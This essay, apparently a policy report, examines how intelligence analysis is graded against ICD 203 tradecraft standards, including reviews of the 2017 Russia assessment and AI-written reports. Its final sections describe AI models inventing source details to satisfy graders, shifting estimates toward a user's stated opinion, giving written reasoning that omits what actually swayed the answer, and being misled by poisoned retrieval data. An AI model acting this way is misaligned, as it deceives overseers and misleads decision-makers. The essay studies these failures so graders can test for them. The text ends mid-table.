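If individuals in the process group were only slightly worse but the group's average forecast was clearly worse, their forecasts must have varied less. People who follow the same guidelines for the same graders may come to think alike, so fewer of their errors cancel out. The two gaps come from different statistical models, so this is only weak evidence. If the effect is real, it matters to any agency that wants to average its analysts' estimates.

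An important weakness of the experiment is that the two groups received different feedback. People judged on accuracy received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned what had happened but got detailed scores only at the end of the season. The accuracy group's advantage may have come from the feedback rather than from how participants were judged. An agency could test this cheaply by giving analysts their accuracy scores in private while still grading them on process. The questions also had clear answers within months, which makes it easier to learn from outcomes. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, ran the experiment, so a test by researchers with no stake in the argument would be valuable.

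### How process grading goes wrong

In all three groups in the tournament, forecasters who reported using more of the course's guidelines were more accurate. The usefulness ratings also correlated with accuracy, at about 0.27 across forecasters. Yet the group with the strongest reason to follow the guidelines and earn high ratings made the worst forecasts. This should worry anyone who designs a rubric, because a sign of good thinking can be a poor thing to reward. Careful people may use more guidelines because they are careful, and rewarding guideline use does not give other people that trait.

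Rewarding process also shifts effort toward writing explanations, which leaves less time to look for evidence. The process and mixed groups received higher usefulness ratings largely because they wrote longer explanations that applied more of the guidelines. People who must justify themselves also tend to reason in the way their audience prefers. *Do the Right Thing*, a study that simulated a meeting about an advertisement, describes how managers who have to justify their responses may favour the decision-making style popular with their colleagues.

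An analyst who only wanted a good grade might write this about Marovia:

> Marovia is likely to take further steps to increase its control over shipping at Kessa in the coming months. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which rests on credible but fragmentary reporting. We assume that the government will continue to put its own interests first. Alternatively, it may seek a compromise, or events may overtake its plans. We would review this judgment if official statements or activity at the port changed. Further restrictions could affect regional trade. This assessment is consistent with our previous reporting.

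A grader with a checklist will find a description of the sources, an approved likelihood term, a confidence level in its own sentence, an assumption, two alternatives, indicators, implications and a comparison with earlier reports, but the minister will learn almost nothing. The alternatives are boilerplate that would fit any country. "Likely" is precise enough for ICD 203, but the analyst has described the event so vaguely that a new form for ships' captains would count as a "further step".

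Tetlock and Mellers give a similar invented example, a forecast about North Korea that would look right whether the new leadership changed nothing, attacked Seoul, opened up the economy or fell in a coup. Agencies worry that numbers give false precision and object that they don't suit unique events. Tetlock and Mellers suspect that self-protection is another reason agencies avoid numbers.

American analysts' apparent default to "moderate" confidence and the Canadian analysts' underconfidence are both consistent with this. Neither proves that grading was the cause, since habit, poor training or ordinary caution could produce the same behaviour.

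### Would Standard 8 and good graders stop this?

Defenders of ICD 203 can reply that the report above violates Standard 8, which forbids vague and evasive judgments. A competent grader would call the main judgment "unclear" and mark down the empty alternatives.

This is a good defence of the directive's text, but a weaker one of how agencies apply it. ODNI normally leaves Standard 8 out of its grading, so analysts who break the rule against empty hedging are usually not marked down for it. When ODNI did apply the standard, in the 2015 financial year, eight years after the first ICD 203, graders found 45% of judgments unclear. They could evidently recognize the fault, but the standard had not prevented it. One year's figure can't show whether reports had become clearer or vaguer since 2007.

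The evidence on graders is mixed. The Melbourne raters complained that ODNI's scale rewarded box-ticking. Managers may also give better process ratings to analysts whose opinions they share, as Tetlock and Mellers warn. The tournament had favourable conditions, with many trained raters who were told to look for insight. Their ratings correlated with accuracy, but longer explanations still got higher ratings. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since readers of the process group's explanations changed their forecasts more often and usually for the better. Good graders can therefore reduce empty compliance, but they can't replace checking whether the forecasts were right.

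The mixed group's results are the best argument for judging analysts on both process and accuracy. Its members forecast about as well as those judged only on accuracy, and their explanations persuaded readers almost as often as the process group's. However, weighting the two equally lets an analyst make up for poor forecasts with polished explanations. Tetlock and Mellers describe a different arrangement, used in banking, where traders earn more for higher returns but can lose their jobs for exceeding risk limits, even if they made money. An agency could similarly require every report to meet the standards on sources and clarity, then judge analysts on the accuracy of forecasts that resolve within a year or so. Long-range assessments would still need process grades, and managers would have to make sure analysts didn't neglect these assessments in favor of questions that could be scored sooner.

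## Can those in power misuse the standards?

Senior officials can overrule analysts who say before publication that a report falls short of tradecraft standards. They can also use the standards later to look for faults in a report because they dislike its conclusion. Officials have been accused of both in the long dispute over the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election.

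President Obama ordered the assessment on 6 December 2016. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote it in a few weeks. All three judged with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. In the declassified version, the US Intelligence Community declined to assess whether the campaign had affected the result.

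### Three reviews of one assessment

The fullest defence of the assessment is in the fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, which the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman released together in April 2020. In 2025 CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who had been Director of National Intelligence in Trump's first term, ordered a second review by the agency's own analysts. Their report is the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025).

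Three weeks after Ratcliffe released that review, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released the House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment (ICA)* (2025). Republican staff had started it in 2017 and finished it in 2020. emptywheel's hostile blog post *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025) lists the report's eight findings, and RealClearInvestigations' sympathetic article *How Obama Admin Turned Unverifiable Report Into Russiagate Dynamite* (2025) quotes the report at length.

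| | Senate Intelligence Committee | CIA | House Intelligence Committee majority staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Several kinds of intelligence support every main line, some better than others | Extensive overall, but the judgment about helping Trump relied on one secret report | Three flawed sources out of 15 became the foundation for the judgment about helping Trump |
| Confidence | The agencies justified their different levels | Should have been moderate, not high | High confidence rested on one unclear fragment |
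| Alternatives | The deadline helped to prevent a formal analysis of competing hypotheses | Authors explored none and left out some contrary reporting | Authors considered none and left out significant contrary intelligence |
| Procedure | Analysts debated freely, without political pressure | Too rushed and secretive, with agency heads too involved | Unnecessarily rushed, and the CIA director overruled his officers |
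| Overall | Sound | Defensible | Mostly sound, except on Putin's intentions |

All three reviews accepted most of the assessment (bottom row), which is more agreement than the public argument would suggest. The full House Intelligence Committee had reached a similar verdict in 2018, finding that most of the judgments used proper tradecraft but those on Putin's strategic intentions did not.

### Disputed facts

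FBI leaders insisted on including in the assessment material from the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia. The dossier was written by a former British intelligence officer whose employer was working for the Clinton campaign. The analysts who wrote the assessment and several senior CIA managers objected that the dossier did not meet even the most basic tradecraft standards. The agency heads put a two-page summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions.

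The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the body of the assessment did not use Steele's information. But the CIA found that the fourth bullet point supporting the judgment about helping Trump, which was in the main text, referred readers to the annex. Both findings can be true if the analysts had reached their judgment without the dossier. The CIA's criticism is still fair, because tradecraft standards apply to what readers see, and a reader would have taken the bullet point for supporting evidence.

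The secret report behind the same judgment included a clause describing Trump as the candidate "whose victory Putin was counting on". A senior CIA officer said that "five people read it five ways". According to RealClearInvestigations, the House staff thought the clause could mean that Putin expected Trump to win, or that he was thinking of the Republican nomination, which was about two weeks away when the source reported it. The staff found no other intelligence to support the authors' interpretation. The CIA checked the raw material in 2025 and concluded that the authors' interpretation fitted it best.

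The rest of the sentence, quoted in Racket News' *Russiagate Explained*, gives the CIA's reading some support. It says Putin had come to believe that Clinton had the better odds, so he can hardly have expected Trump to beat her. But even the best reading of an ambiguous clause can be wrong, so the assessment should have told readers that the clause was ambiguous.

The reviews also differ in what they report about pressure on the analysts. Everyone the Senate committee interviewed said they had seen no attempt to politicize the findings, and the drafters consistently said they had not felt pushed towards a conclusion. But the CIA found that its then director, John Brennan, had sent his staff a message one business day before the only meeting to coordinate the draft. He told them that he and the heads of the FBI and ODNI strongly agreed on the "scope, nature, and intent" of the Russian interference.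 Some managers who would normally have reviewed the draft opted out, partly because their leaders were so prominent in the process.

A later release, ODNI's *Russia Hoax Whistleblower Threatened, Multiple Attempts to Report Wrongdoing Were Ignored*, contains an intelligence official's claim that a supervisor tried to pressure them into endorsing the key findings. The Senate committee mainly questioned people who had worked on the assessment, so it may have missed pressure on others. Analysts may also defer to their director without noticing it, or may not want to admit it.

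### What counts as high confidence?

The reviewers also applied different tests, so better facts would not settle every disagreement. ICD 203 does not define high confidence, but an annex to the assessment said that high-confidence judgments generally rest on "high-quality information from multiple sources". By that definition, a judgment that relies mainly on one report deserves moderate confidence at most, which is the level the NSA chose.

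The Senate committee instead asked whether each agency could reasonably defend its confidence level and had debated it openly, and decided that both were true. It also counted Russian leaders' public comments and state media as support for the judgment. The CIA reviewers agreed that these made the judgment plausible, but pointed out that the argument then depended on most analysts' inference that attacking Clinton in a two-person race amounted to supporting Trump.

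The two reviews had the same evidence on alternatives. The Senate committee asked the National Intelligence Council's senior officer for Russia what the authors could have done with more time. She said, as the CIA quotes her, that they could have examined "alternative scenarios or disconfirming evidence" more fully. The CIA treated this as a sign of weak tradecraft, but the Senate committee accepted the deadline as part of the reason for not using a formal technique and still called the tradecraft proper.

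The assessment could leave out a formal technique without breaking ICD 203, but it should not have left out plausible alternatives. The CIA found that the assessment had not cited credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. Even on a short deadline, it was wrong to cite the part of one report that supported the assessment's other judgments and omit the part that conflicted with its judgment about Putin's preference.

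The Melbourne experiment showed that even raters with no stake in the result disagree about tradecraft. A reviewer who does have a stake can choose the more convenient reading of a vague standard, perhaps without realizing it. A clear rule is harder to bend. Obama had also asked for recommendations on preventing future interference, but the authors deliberately made none, following the rule that intelligence agencies do not make policy.

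### One weak judgment in a strong report

The CIA reviewers and the House staff found many of the same faults but gave them different weight. The CIA reviewers counted 173 intelligence reports and 74 open-source citations in the assessment. They judged it more rigorous than most in some respects, such as identifying gaps in the intelligence. Seven of the House staff's eight findings were about the judgment about helping Trump.

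A total score would hide this disagreement. A report can earn high marks for sourcing, clarity and logic while its most politically important sentence has weak support. Its defenders can then cite the total when critics point to that sentence. Graders could avoid this by scoring each key judgment separately, after deciding which ones matter most to readers.

Evidence that appeared later cannot show whether the analysts did their job properly. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) defend the judgment partly because later investigations confirmed it. Emptywheel cites an email, made public in July 2017, that offered Trump's son information as part of the Russian government's support for his father. The email helps show whether the judgment was true, but the analysts did not have it in 2016.

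The House staff were therefore right to try to grade the assessment on the intelligence available in late December 2016, but they did not always do so. Emptywheel found that they used a 2018 indictment to support their own argument. A weakly supported judgment can still be true, so even if the assessment broke ICD 203, that would not show that Putin had no preference.

### From poor tradecraft to "treasonous conspiracy"

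Gabbard's office made a much more serious accusation than the reviews did. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) claims that the House report and other records confirm a "treasonous conspiracy" by Obama and his advisers to produce an assessment they knew was false. Gabbard alleged poor sourcing, suppressed evidence and violations of tradecraft standards. The release did not mention the House staff's first finding, that most of the judgments were sound. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Obama officials, and the attorney general ordered a grand jury that could hear evidence, according to the Daily Herald.

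A tradecraft review can't establish a conspiracy, because it examines what a report says and how people produced it, and haste, overconfidence and deceit can all cause the same faults. To show deceit, ODNI would need evidence that officials did not believe the judgment. But in one of the most damaging quotations in its release, a CIA officer says that when colleagues confronted Brennan with the dossier's flaws, he replied, "Yes, but doesn't it ring true?" That is a terrible test of a source, but it suggests that he believed the dossier.

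Brennan's conduct is still the best-documented example here of a senior official overriding the standards. The CIA's head of analysis warned him in writing that including the dossier in any form put "the credibility of the entire paper" at risk. The two leaders of the CIA's Russia centre wanted to remove the judgment about helping Trump because it was weakly supported and the report did not need it. These officers raised the right objections before publication but lacked the authority to enforce them.

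The CIA's review system also failed. The agency routinely reviews its work on controversial subjects afterwards, but officers said it did not review this assessment at the time because the subject was too politically sensitive. The first internal review came more than eight years later, on the orders of a director appointed by the president whose election the assessment concerned.

Every later reviewer had some stake in the outcome, so their most credible findings are the ones that went against their own interests. A Republican-led Senate committee endorsed an assessment that a Republican president hated. Analysts working for a director he had appointed called it defensible, but also criticized their own agency's confidence level. These findings suggest that the assessment was mostly sound but expressed too much confidence in one judgment and left out alternatives to it. They do not support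 the claim that officials invented it.

### The Tren de Aragua memorandum

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. But the National Intelligence Council judged in a memorandum dated 7 April that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, believing that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate.

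Shortly before the council finished the memorandum, Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, emailed to ask for some rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The main conclusion stayed the same. In May, Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the removals, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

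Senior officials can properly ask for more analysis, and the FBI's dissent gave them grounds to do so. But the reason in Kent's email conflicts with ICD 203, which bars analysts from shaping their work to suit an agenda or policy viewpoint. ODNI does not appear to have published any review showing which tradecraft standards the memorandum broke. Without one, outsiders cannot check whether the two officials lost their posts for poor analysis or for an unwelcome conclusion.

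### The 19 withdrawn reports

In February 2026 the CIA announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 finished reports from the previous decade because they did not meet its standards of objectivity. The official case is reasonable on its face, since readers may still be relying on old reports and an agency that finds bias in them should correct them. Critics worried that the agency had chosen reports on subjects the administration disliked.

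The way an agency selects reports for review matters because a determined reviewer can find something wrong with most reports. Suppose an ordinary report has a 20% chance of a clear fault on each of eight standards, and that the faults are independent. The chance of at least one fault is:

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$$

A director who picked 19 reports only because he disliked their conclusions could expect to find faults in about 16 of them. The criticisms might all be accurate, but they would not show that these reports were worse than the rest. The 20% figure is invented, and real faults probably cluster in the same weak reports, which would make the number of faulty reports lower than 16. But the example shows why ODNI's practice of grading a random sample is a valuable protection.

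The CIA could answer this criticism by mixing the 19 reports with a random selection of others from the same years. Outside graders with security clearances would score them all without knowing which were which. If the 19 scored clearly worse on objectivity, the agency would have good evidence for its decision.

Graders may mark down conclusions they dislike, even when they don't know why an agency chose a report. To measure this bias, an agency could write two versions of an invented report, with equally strong evidence but opposite conclusions, and give each grader one at random. Any consistent difference in scores would come from the graders' views, since the analysis would be equally good in both versions.

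### The ombudsman's position

When analysts complain of political pressure, ODNI's Analytic Ombudsman can give advice, arbitrate and open an inquiry, but the law places the post inside ODNI. If the pressure came from the Director or the Director's staff, the ombudsman has to question the leaders of their own organization. The ombudsmen at the CIA and other agencies have the same difficulty.

The post still has some use because an ombudsman can be candid with the Director, but the ombudsman can't control how the Director uses the findings. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported that politics had affected analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that some analysts working on China had held back judgments that might support Trump's policies, while officials had delayed or softened findings on Russia. Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, cited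 the criticism of the China analysts in support of his own view.

A rubric can restrain an official only if the graders don't depend on that official for their jobs, their choice of which reports to grade, or permission to publish. The law separates ODNI's reviewers from the reports' authors, which gives the grades some protection from authors who want high marks, but the grades have no protection from a Director who wants a particular report to pass or fail.

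### ODNI after the cuts

ODNI had about 2,000 employees when Trump's second term began and little more than half that number by mid-2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Some of the 200 people who left that summer lost their jobs, but more had to return to the agencies that had lent them to ODNI. Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience.

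The administration and its supporters argue that ODNI had become bloated. ODNI says that Gabbard's cuts saved nearly $1 billion, and one person quoted in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* called Pulte's first removals thoughtful and methodical. But about 20 people left or lost their posts at the National Intelligence Council, including senior officers who oversaw analysis on Russia, China and Europe, and ODNI put the official in charge of the council on leave. The CIA had also stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments because of a dispute with ODNI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director*. This removes a check on those assessments, because an agency that doesn't take part can't dissent.

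Jay Clayton, who has since become Director, is reversing some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) describes his changes as an attempt to undo the work of his last two predecessors. In early November 2026 NBC News reported that he was asking some former staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). So far he has concentrated on people whom ODNI had sent back to their own agencies. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) quotes more of the NBC report.

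Press accounts of the cuts do not give the number of people who still grade reports or work for the ombudsman. The Director no longer has to brief Congress each year on the results of the reviews, so they could become rarer or less independent without outsiders finding out for years.

### Proposals for reform

The CIA's 2025 review recommends giving analysts more time and equal access to the evidence, and limiting the role of agency heads. The agency says it set clear rules before the 2024 election for its director's part in assessments of election interference. These changes would have helped in 2016, but a director can suspend an internal rule.

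Some Republicans want to shrink ODNI much further or abolish it. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has long argued for "downsizing, if not outright eliminating" it. Abolishing ODNI would remove one place where political appointees can interfere with analysis. But unless Congress moved the community-wide reviews elsewhere, it would also end them and leave each agency to grade its own work.

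Congress could instead make the graders harder to control. It could give the ombudsman a fixed term, as members of the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board have, and require the Director to explain any dismissal. It could also let the ombudsman send findings directly to the House and Senate intelligence committees. For the most disputed reports, Congress could appoint a panel chosen by both parties and publish each member's scores before the panel discusses them. If the scores split along party lines, readers would know not to treat the panel's verdict as a neutral finding about tradecraft.

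## Does analysis written by AI meet the standards?

CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes a report with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico story, also goes further and calls the report fully autonomous.

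The CIA does not appear to have published the report or named its subject, so nobody outside the agency can grade it. It is also unclear whether ICD 203 applied. The directive covers finished analysis, but at the CIA an "intelligence report" can be raw reporting, meaning a write-up of what a source said.

Ellis's plans for the next few years affect finished analysis more directly. He said AI "coworkers" would not do analysts' thinking, but would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Helping to draft key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because a key judgment is the report's conclusion, and whoever chooses between "likely" and "very likely" is doing the analysis. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

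Checking drafts against the standards is probably safer for some faults, such as a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, which a program can easily spot. The danger comes when the tool also repairs the faults. The first draft about the port of Kessa said only that "sources report" preparations for a closure. A model told to bring that sentence up to Standard 1 could write "a harbour official with direct access reports", which would satisfy a grader even if the model had invented that detail.

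The CIA's leaders want to adopt AI quickly. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," Director John Ratcliffe said (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete if it doesn't change. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, of the Office of Naval Intelligence, warns instead that digital platforms reward speed and easy reading, which can gradually wear away deeper understanding without causing any error that people notice at the time.

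### The directive on AI

The main rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, dated 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It makes intelligence staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject AI output. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also be able to audit their AI systems and must keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance.

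One clause on tradecraft requires agencies, when relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in ICD 206. The requirement applies to the tool, and the analyst remains responsible for the report.

The directive has some gaps. Apart from its risk-management section, it does not cover free public AI that an agency uses lawfully, unmodified, and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who lawfully used a free chatbot for unclassified background research might therefore have no duty under the directive to tell readers. The phrase "substantially influenced" is also open to interpretation. If a model suggests five explanations and the analyst develops one in her own words, she may honestly think the report is all hers.

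On analytic bias, the directive only refers agencies to ICD 203. But McMahon (2024) points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that ICD 203 does not explicitly discuss the role of technology. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard, wants ODNI to amend ICD 203 to make clear that the human analyst is responsible for the analysis.

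The Cipher Brief's opinion article on decision advantage proposes that the standards should also cover the data given to the AI, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing the model. Prompts matter because they can contain the conclusion. "Why is Marovia about to close the port?" will probably produce a different report from "What is Marovia planning at the port?" A strict grader could already ask for the prompt under Standard 1, which covers methods as well as sources, but few would think to.

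The rules on sourcing have changed faster. ODNI's December 2024 standard on citing public and commercial information covers services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT ICD 206 01* adds that the standard tells analysts how to document their use of an AI tool, which neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 does. In March 2026 ODNI was drafting a framework to speed up AI adoption, but Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes it as mainly about cybersecurity and other technical tools.

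None of these documents explains how to check whether a model's output meets the standards. The intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing listed this as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

### Do the sources support the claims?

Language models sometimes state things that are false or that their sources do not support, an error known as hallucination. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. This helps, but the Air Force staff note that a model can still invent a source, and that the same input can produce different outputs.

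Very few researchers have measured how often AI hallucinates in intelligence work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it from start to finish in a system built for open-source intelligence. That system, which used retrieval, had a hallucination rate of 4% under conditions the reviewers call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

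Even 4% would be a lot in a long report. If it meant that each claim had a 4% chance of being unsupported, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a report with 25 claims would be:

$$1 - 0.96^{25} \approx 0.64$$

Human analysts make sourcing errors too, but nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for them. An agency could measure both rates with fairly little work. To estimate a rate of around 4% to within two percentage points, it would need to check about 370 randomly chosen claims from analysts' reports against their sources, and another 370 from reports written by AI.

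The review also shows that AI's performance depends heavily on the test. In one benchmark of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91% correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. Another benchmark copied the work of threat analysts, who sort through incoming material, investigate it and write a report. None of the models tested on it reached a standard that analysts would accept for report quality or for describing complex attackers. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They are still a good reason not to infer the quality of a model's reports from its exam results.

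An invented source is also the easiest sourcing error to catch, because a program can look it up. A claim that slightly misstates a real source is harder to catch. Suppose the harbour official in Kessa reported that managers had told pilots to refuse foreign bookings after 15 June, and the model wrote that the government had ordered the port to close. The endnote would lead to a real document about the right port on the right date, and a hurried grader would accept the claim.

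McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team reporting that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. A model that summarizes this as "the subject drove evasively" has turned information into a judgment, which Standard 3 is meant to prevent. McMahon wants the model to quote the facts exactly, mark its interpretation separately, and cite a source for the idea that such driving suggests an attempt to escape surveillance.

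A grader cannot find what the model left out by checking its citations. If the retrieval program never found the port company's berth sales, the report would mislead even if every citation were accurate. The grader would have to search the same collection independently.

Adversaries could exploit this too. ICD 206 lets analysts warn readers that a source may be trying to deceive, but an adversary could plant deceptive material in any of the thousands of web pages an AI system reads. Palmieri and colleagues found that evaluations of systems that search and act on their own had all been run in benign conditions, even though other researchers had documented attacks such as poisoning the databases these systems rely on.

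### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A model can use the approved terms for likelihood correctly and still be badly calibrated. The only way to test its calibration is to collect its forecasts and compare the likelihoods it gave with how often the events happened.

This test is much easier to run on models than on people. Two analysts might need almost 18 years to make enough judgments for a fair comparison of their accuracy. Two models could answer the same 350 or so questions in an afternoon, and the agency would then only have to wait for the outcomes. The strongest argument for grading people on process is that their outcomes arrive too slowly. That argument mostly doesn't apply to an AI system's short-range forecasts, although it still holds for questions that take ten years to resolve.

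The test has to use future events, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of past ones. If someone asks a model trained in 2026 about the chance of an invasion in 2022, it may repeat the known outcome instead of making a forecast. The agency also has to keep a copy of the model it tested, because if it replaces the model every few months, the record will describe a system that nobody uses any more.

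ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes only questions about events that have not happened yet. When it began in 2024, expert human forecasters were more accurate than the best models. Models have improved greatly since then, so that ranking may no longer hold. Its questions are shorter and clearer than many intelligence questions.

A model that forecasts well in a benchmark may not forecast well in a report. It might give a probability of 70% when asked for a number, then write that the port is "very likely" to close because the phrase suits the paragraph. A grader could check for this with Lehner and colleagues' method, by comparing the probability that readers infer from the report with the number the model gave.

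### Are the alternatives real?

Thinking of a good alternative explanation takes a human analyst time and effort, so a report with three of them is at least a hint that somebody worked on the question. A model can produce twenty in seconds. The article in The Cipher Brief describes this as an opportunity, since analysts could test competing hypotheses on a scale that was never practical before. This speed also makes a paragraph of alternatives much weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be.

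McMahon suggests a stricter requirement, that the tool explain why each alternative is less convincing than the main judgment, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the reasoning. This would expose boilerplate such as "events may overtake the government's plans". But a fluent model can write a plausible explanation for rejecting almost any alternative, including the correct one.

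A grader can learn more by testing whether new evidence changes the model's estimates for its alternatives. Suppose a model writes that Marovia will probably close the port and mentions a bluff as an alternative. The grader then adds a reliable report that the president told his cabinet he would never close it. If the estimate for a bluff barely changes, the alternative played no real part in the analysis. The grader could also give the model an old case with the names changed, leave the true explanation out of the instructions, and check whether the model proposes it.

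Ten analysts at an agency, working separately, might come up with ten different lists of alternatives, some of them odd and one of them including the right answer. If they all ask the same AI model, they will probably get much the same list. Each report could then earn full marks under Standard 4 even though the agency as a whole considers fewer possibilities than before.

### Do the judgments stay the same when the question is reworded?

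Consistency is useful to test because it can be checked before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the port of Kessa will close before 30 June. In a separate session, it gives a 45% chance that the port will stay open until then. The second answer implies a 55% chance of closure, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

The gap between the two answers also puts a minimum on the model's error. Call the two estimates of a closure $f_1$ and $f_2$, and let $p$ be the true probability. Whatever $p$ is:

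$$\frac{(f_1-p)^2 + (f_2-p)^2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}$$

The left side is the average amount that these errors add to the expected Brier score. With estimates of 70% and 55%, the minimum is only about 0.006, and even a gap of 50 points raises it to only 0.063. Small inconsistencies are therefore weak evidence about accuracy. Perfect consistency is even weaker evidence, since a model that answers 50% to every question will never contradict itself in this way.

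People do badly on such tests too, as the British experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) showed. A model's inconsistency is easier to correct than a person's, because an agency can ask the model the same question in ten ways and average the answers.

Rewording a question matters more when the new wording reveals what the person asking wants to hear. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A grader could ask for the chance of a closure three times, once neutrally, once after "the minister believes this is a bluff" and once after "the minister believes the closure is certain". The minister's opinion is not evidence about Marovia, so the estimate should stay the same. If it shifts toward the minister's opinion, the model fails the broad standard on political independence, however well it does on the nine tradecraft standards.

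An official who wants a particular conclusion may not even need to reword the question. Suppose a model says that Marovia is bluffing in one run out of five, purely because of randomness in how it generates text. The chance of getting that answer at least once in ten runs is:

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The official could then circulate the convenient version, and a grader who saw only that report might find nothing wrong. An analyst under such pressure can refuse or complain to the ombudsman, but pressure on a model leaves no trace unless the system records every run. An audit should therefore cover the discarded versions as well as the published one.

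Standard 7 requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. With AI, the change may come from a new model and have nothing to do with Marovia. An agency can separate the two causes by giving the new model the old evidence, as in this invented example:

| Model | Evidence | Estimated chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Old | April | 35% |
| New | April | 50% |
| New | June | 65% |

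Half of the 30-point increase in the estimated risk came from the software, but a reader who saw only the first and last figures would attribute all of it to events. ICD 505 requires agencies to warn the community's chief AI officer about changes that could seriously harm another agency's work. The minister needs to know too, and the paragraph that Standard 7 already requires is the natural place to say so.

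### Does the written argument show how the model reached its answer?

In all of these tests, reviewers use the standards to judge process, but they grade a text that may not show how the author reached the conclusion. A report can cite the harbour official and reason carefully from what he said even though the conclusion came from somewhere else.

This is true of people too. Some of Baron and Hershey's students wrongly believed they had ignored the outcomes, and some of the British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. Analysts also write their reports after making up their minds, and a tidy argument may leave out the hunch that came first.

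Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test this is to add something to the prompt that could sway the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

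Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked two of these models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note saying what a professor thought. When the hint changed a model's choice, the written reasoning usually did not mention it.

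In another study that year, Anthropic researchers looked inside a model while it added two-digit numbers. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its answer was correct and the method it described was valid, but it hadn't used that method.

These experiments used models that are now more than a year old, and mostly short questions with a planted influence. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without working through it in writing, the answer probably depends more on the written steps, so they reveal more about how the model reached it. Written reasoning has some value as evidence, but a grader can't assume that it is complete. The finished report is less direct evidence, because the model writes it for the reader after the reasoning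 is over.

Models have one great advantage over people here, which is that a grader can change the evidence and ask again. Nobody can make an analyst forget the harbour official and reconsider the question from the start. Suppose a model's report says that its judgment depends mainly on the official, and a grader runs it again several times with different pieces of evidence removed. These average results are invented:

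| Evidence given to the model | Estimated chance of closure |
|---|---|
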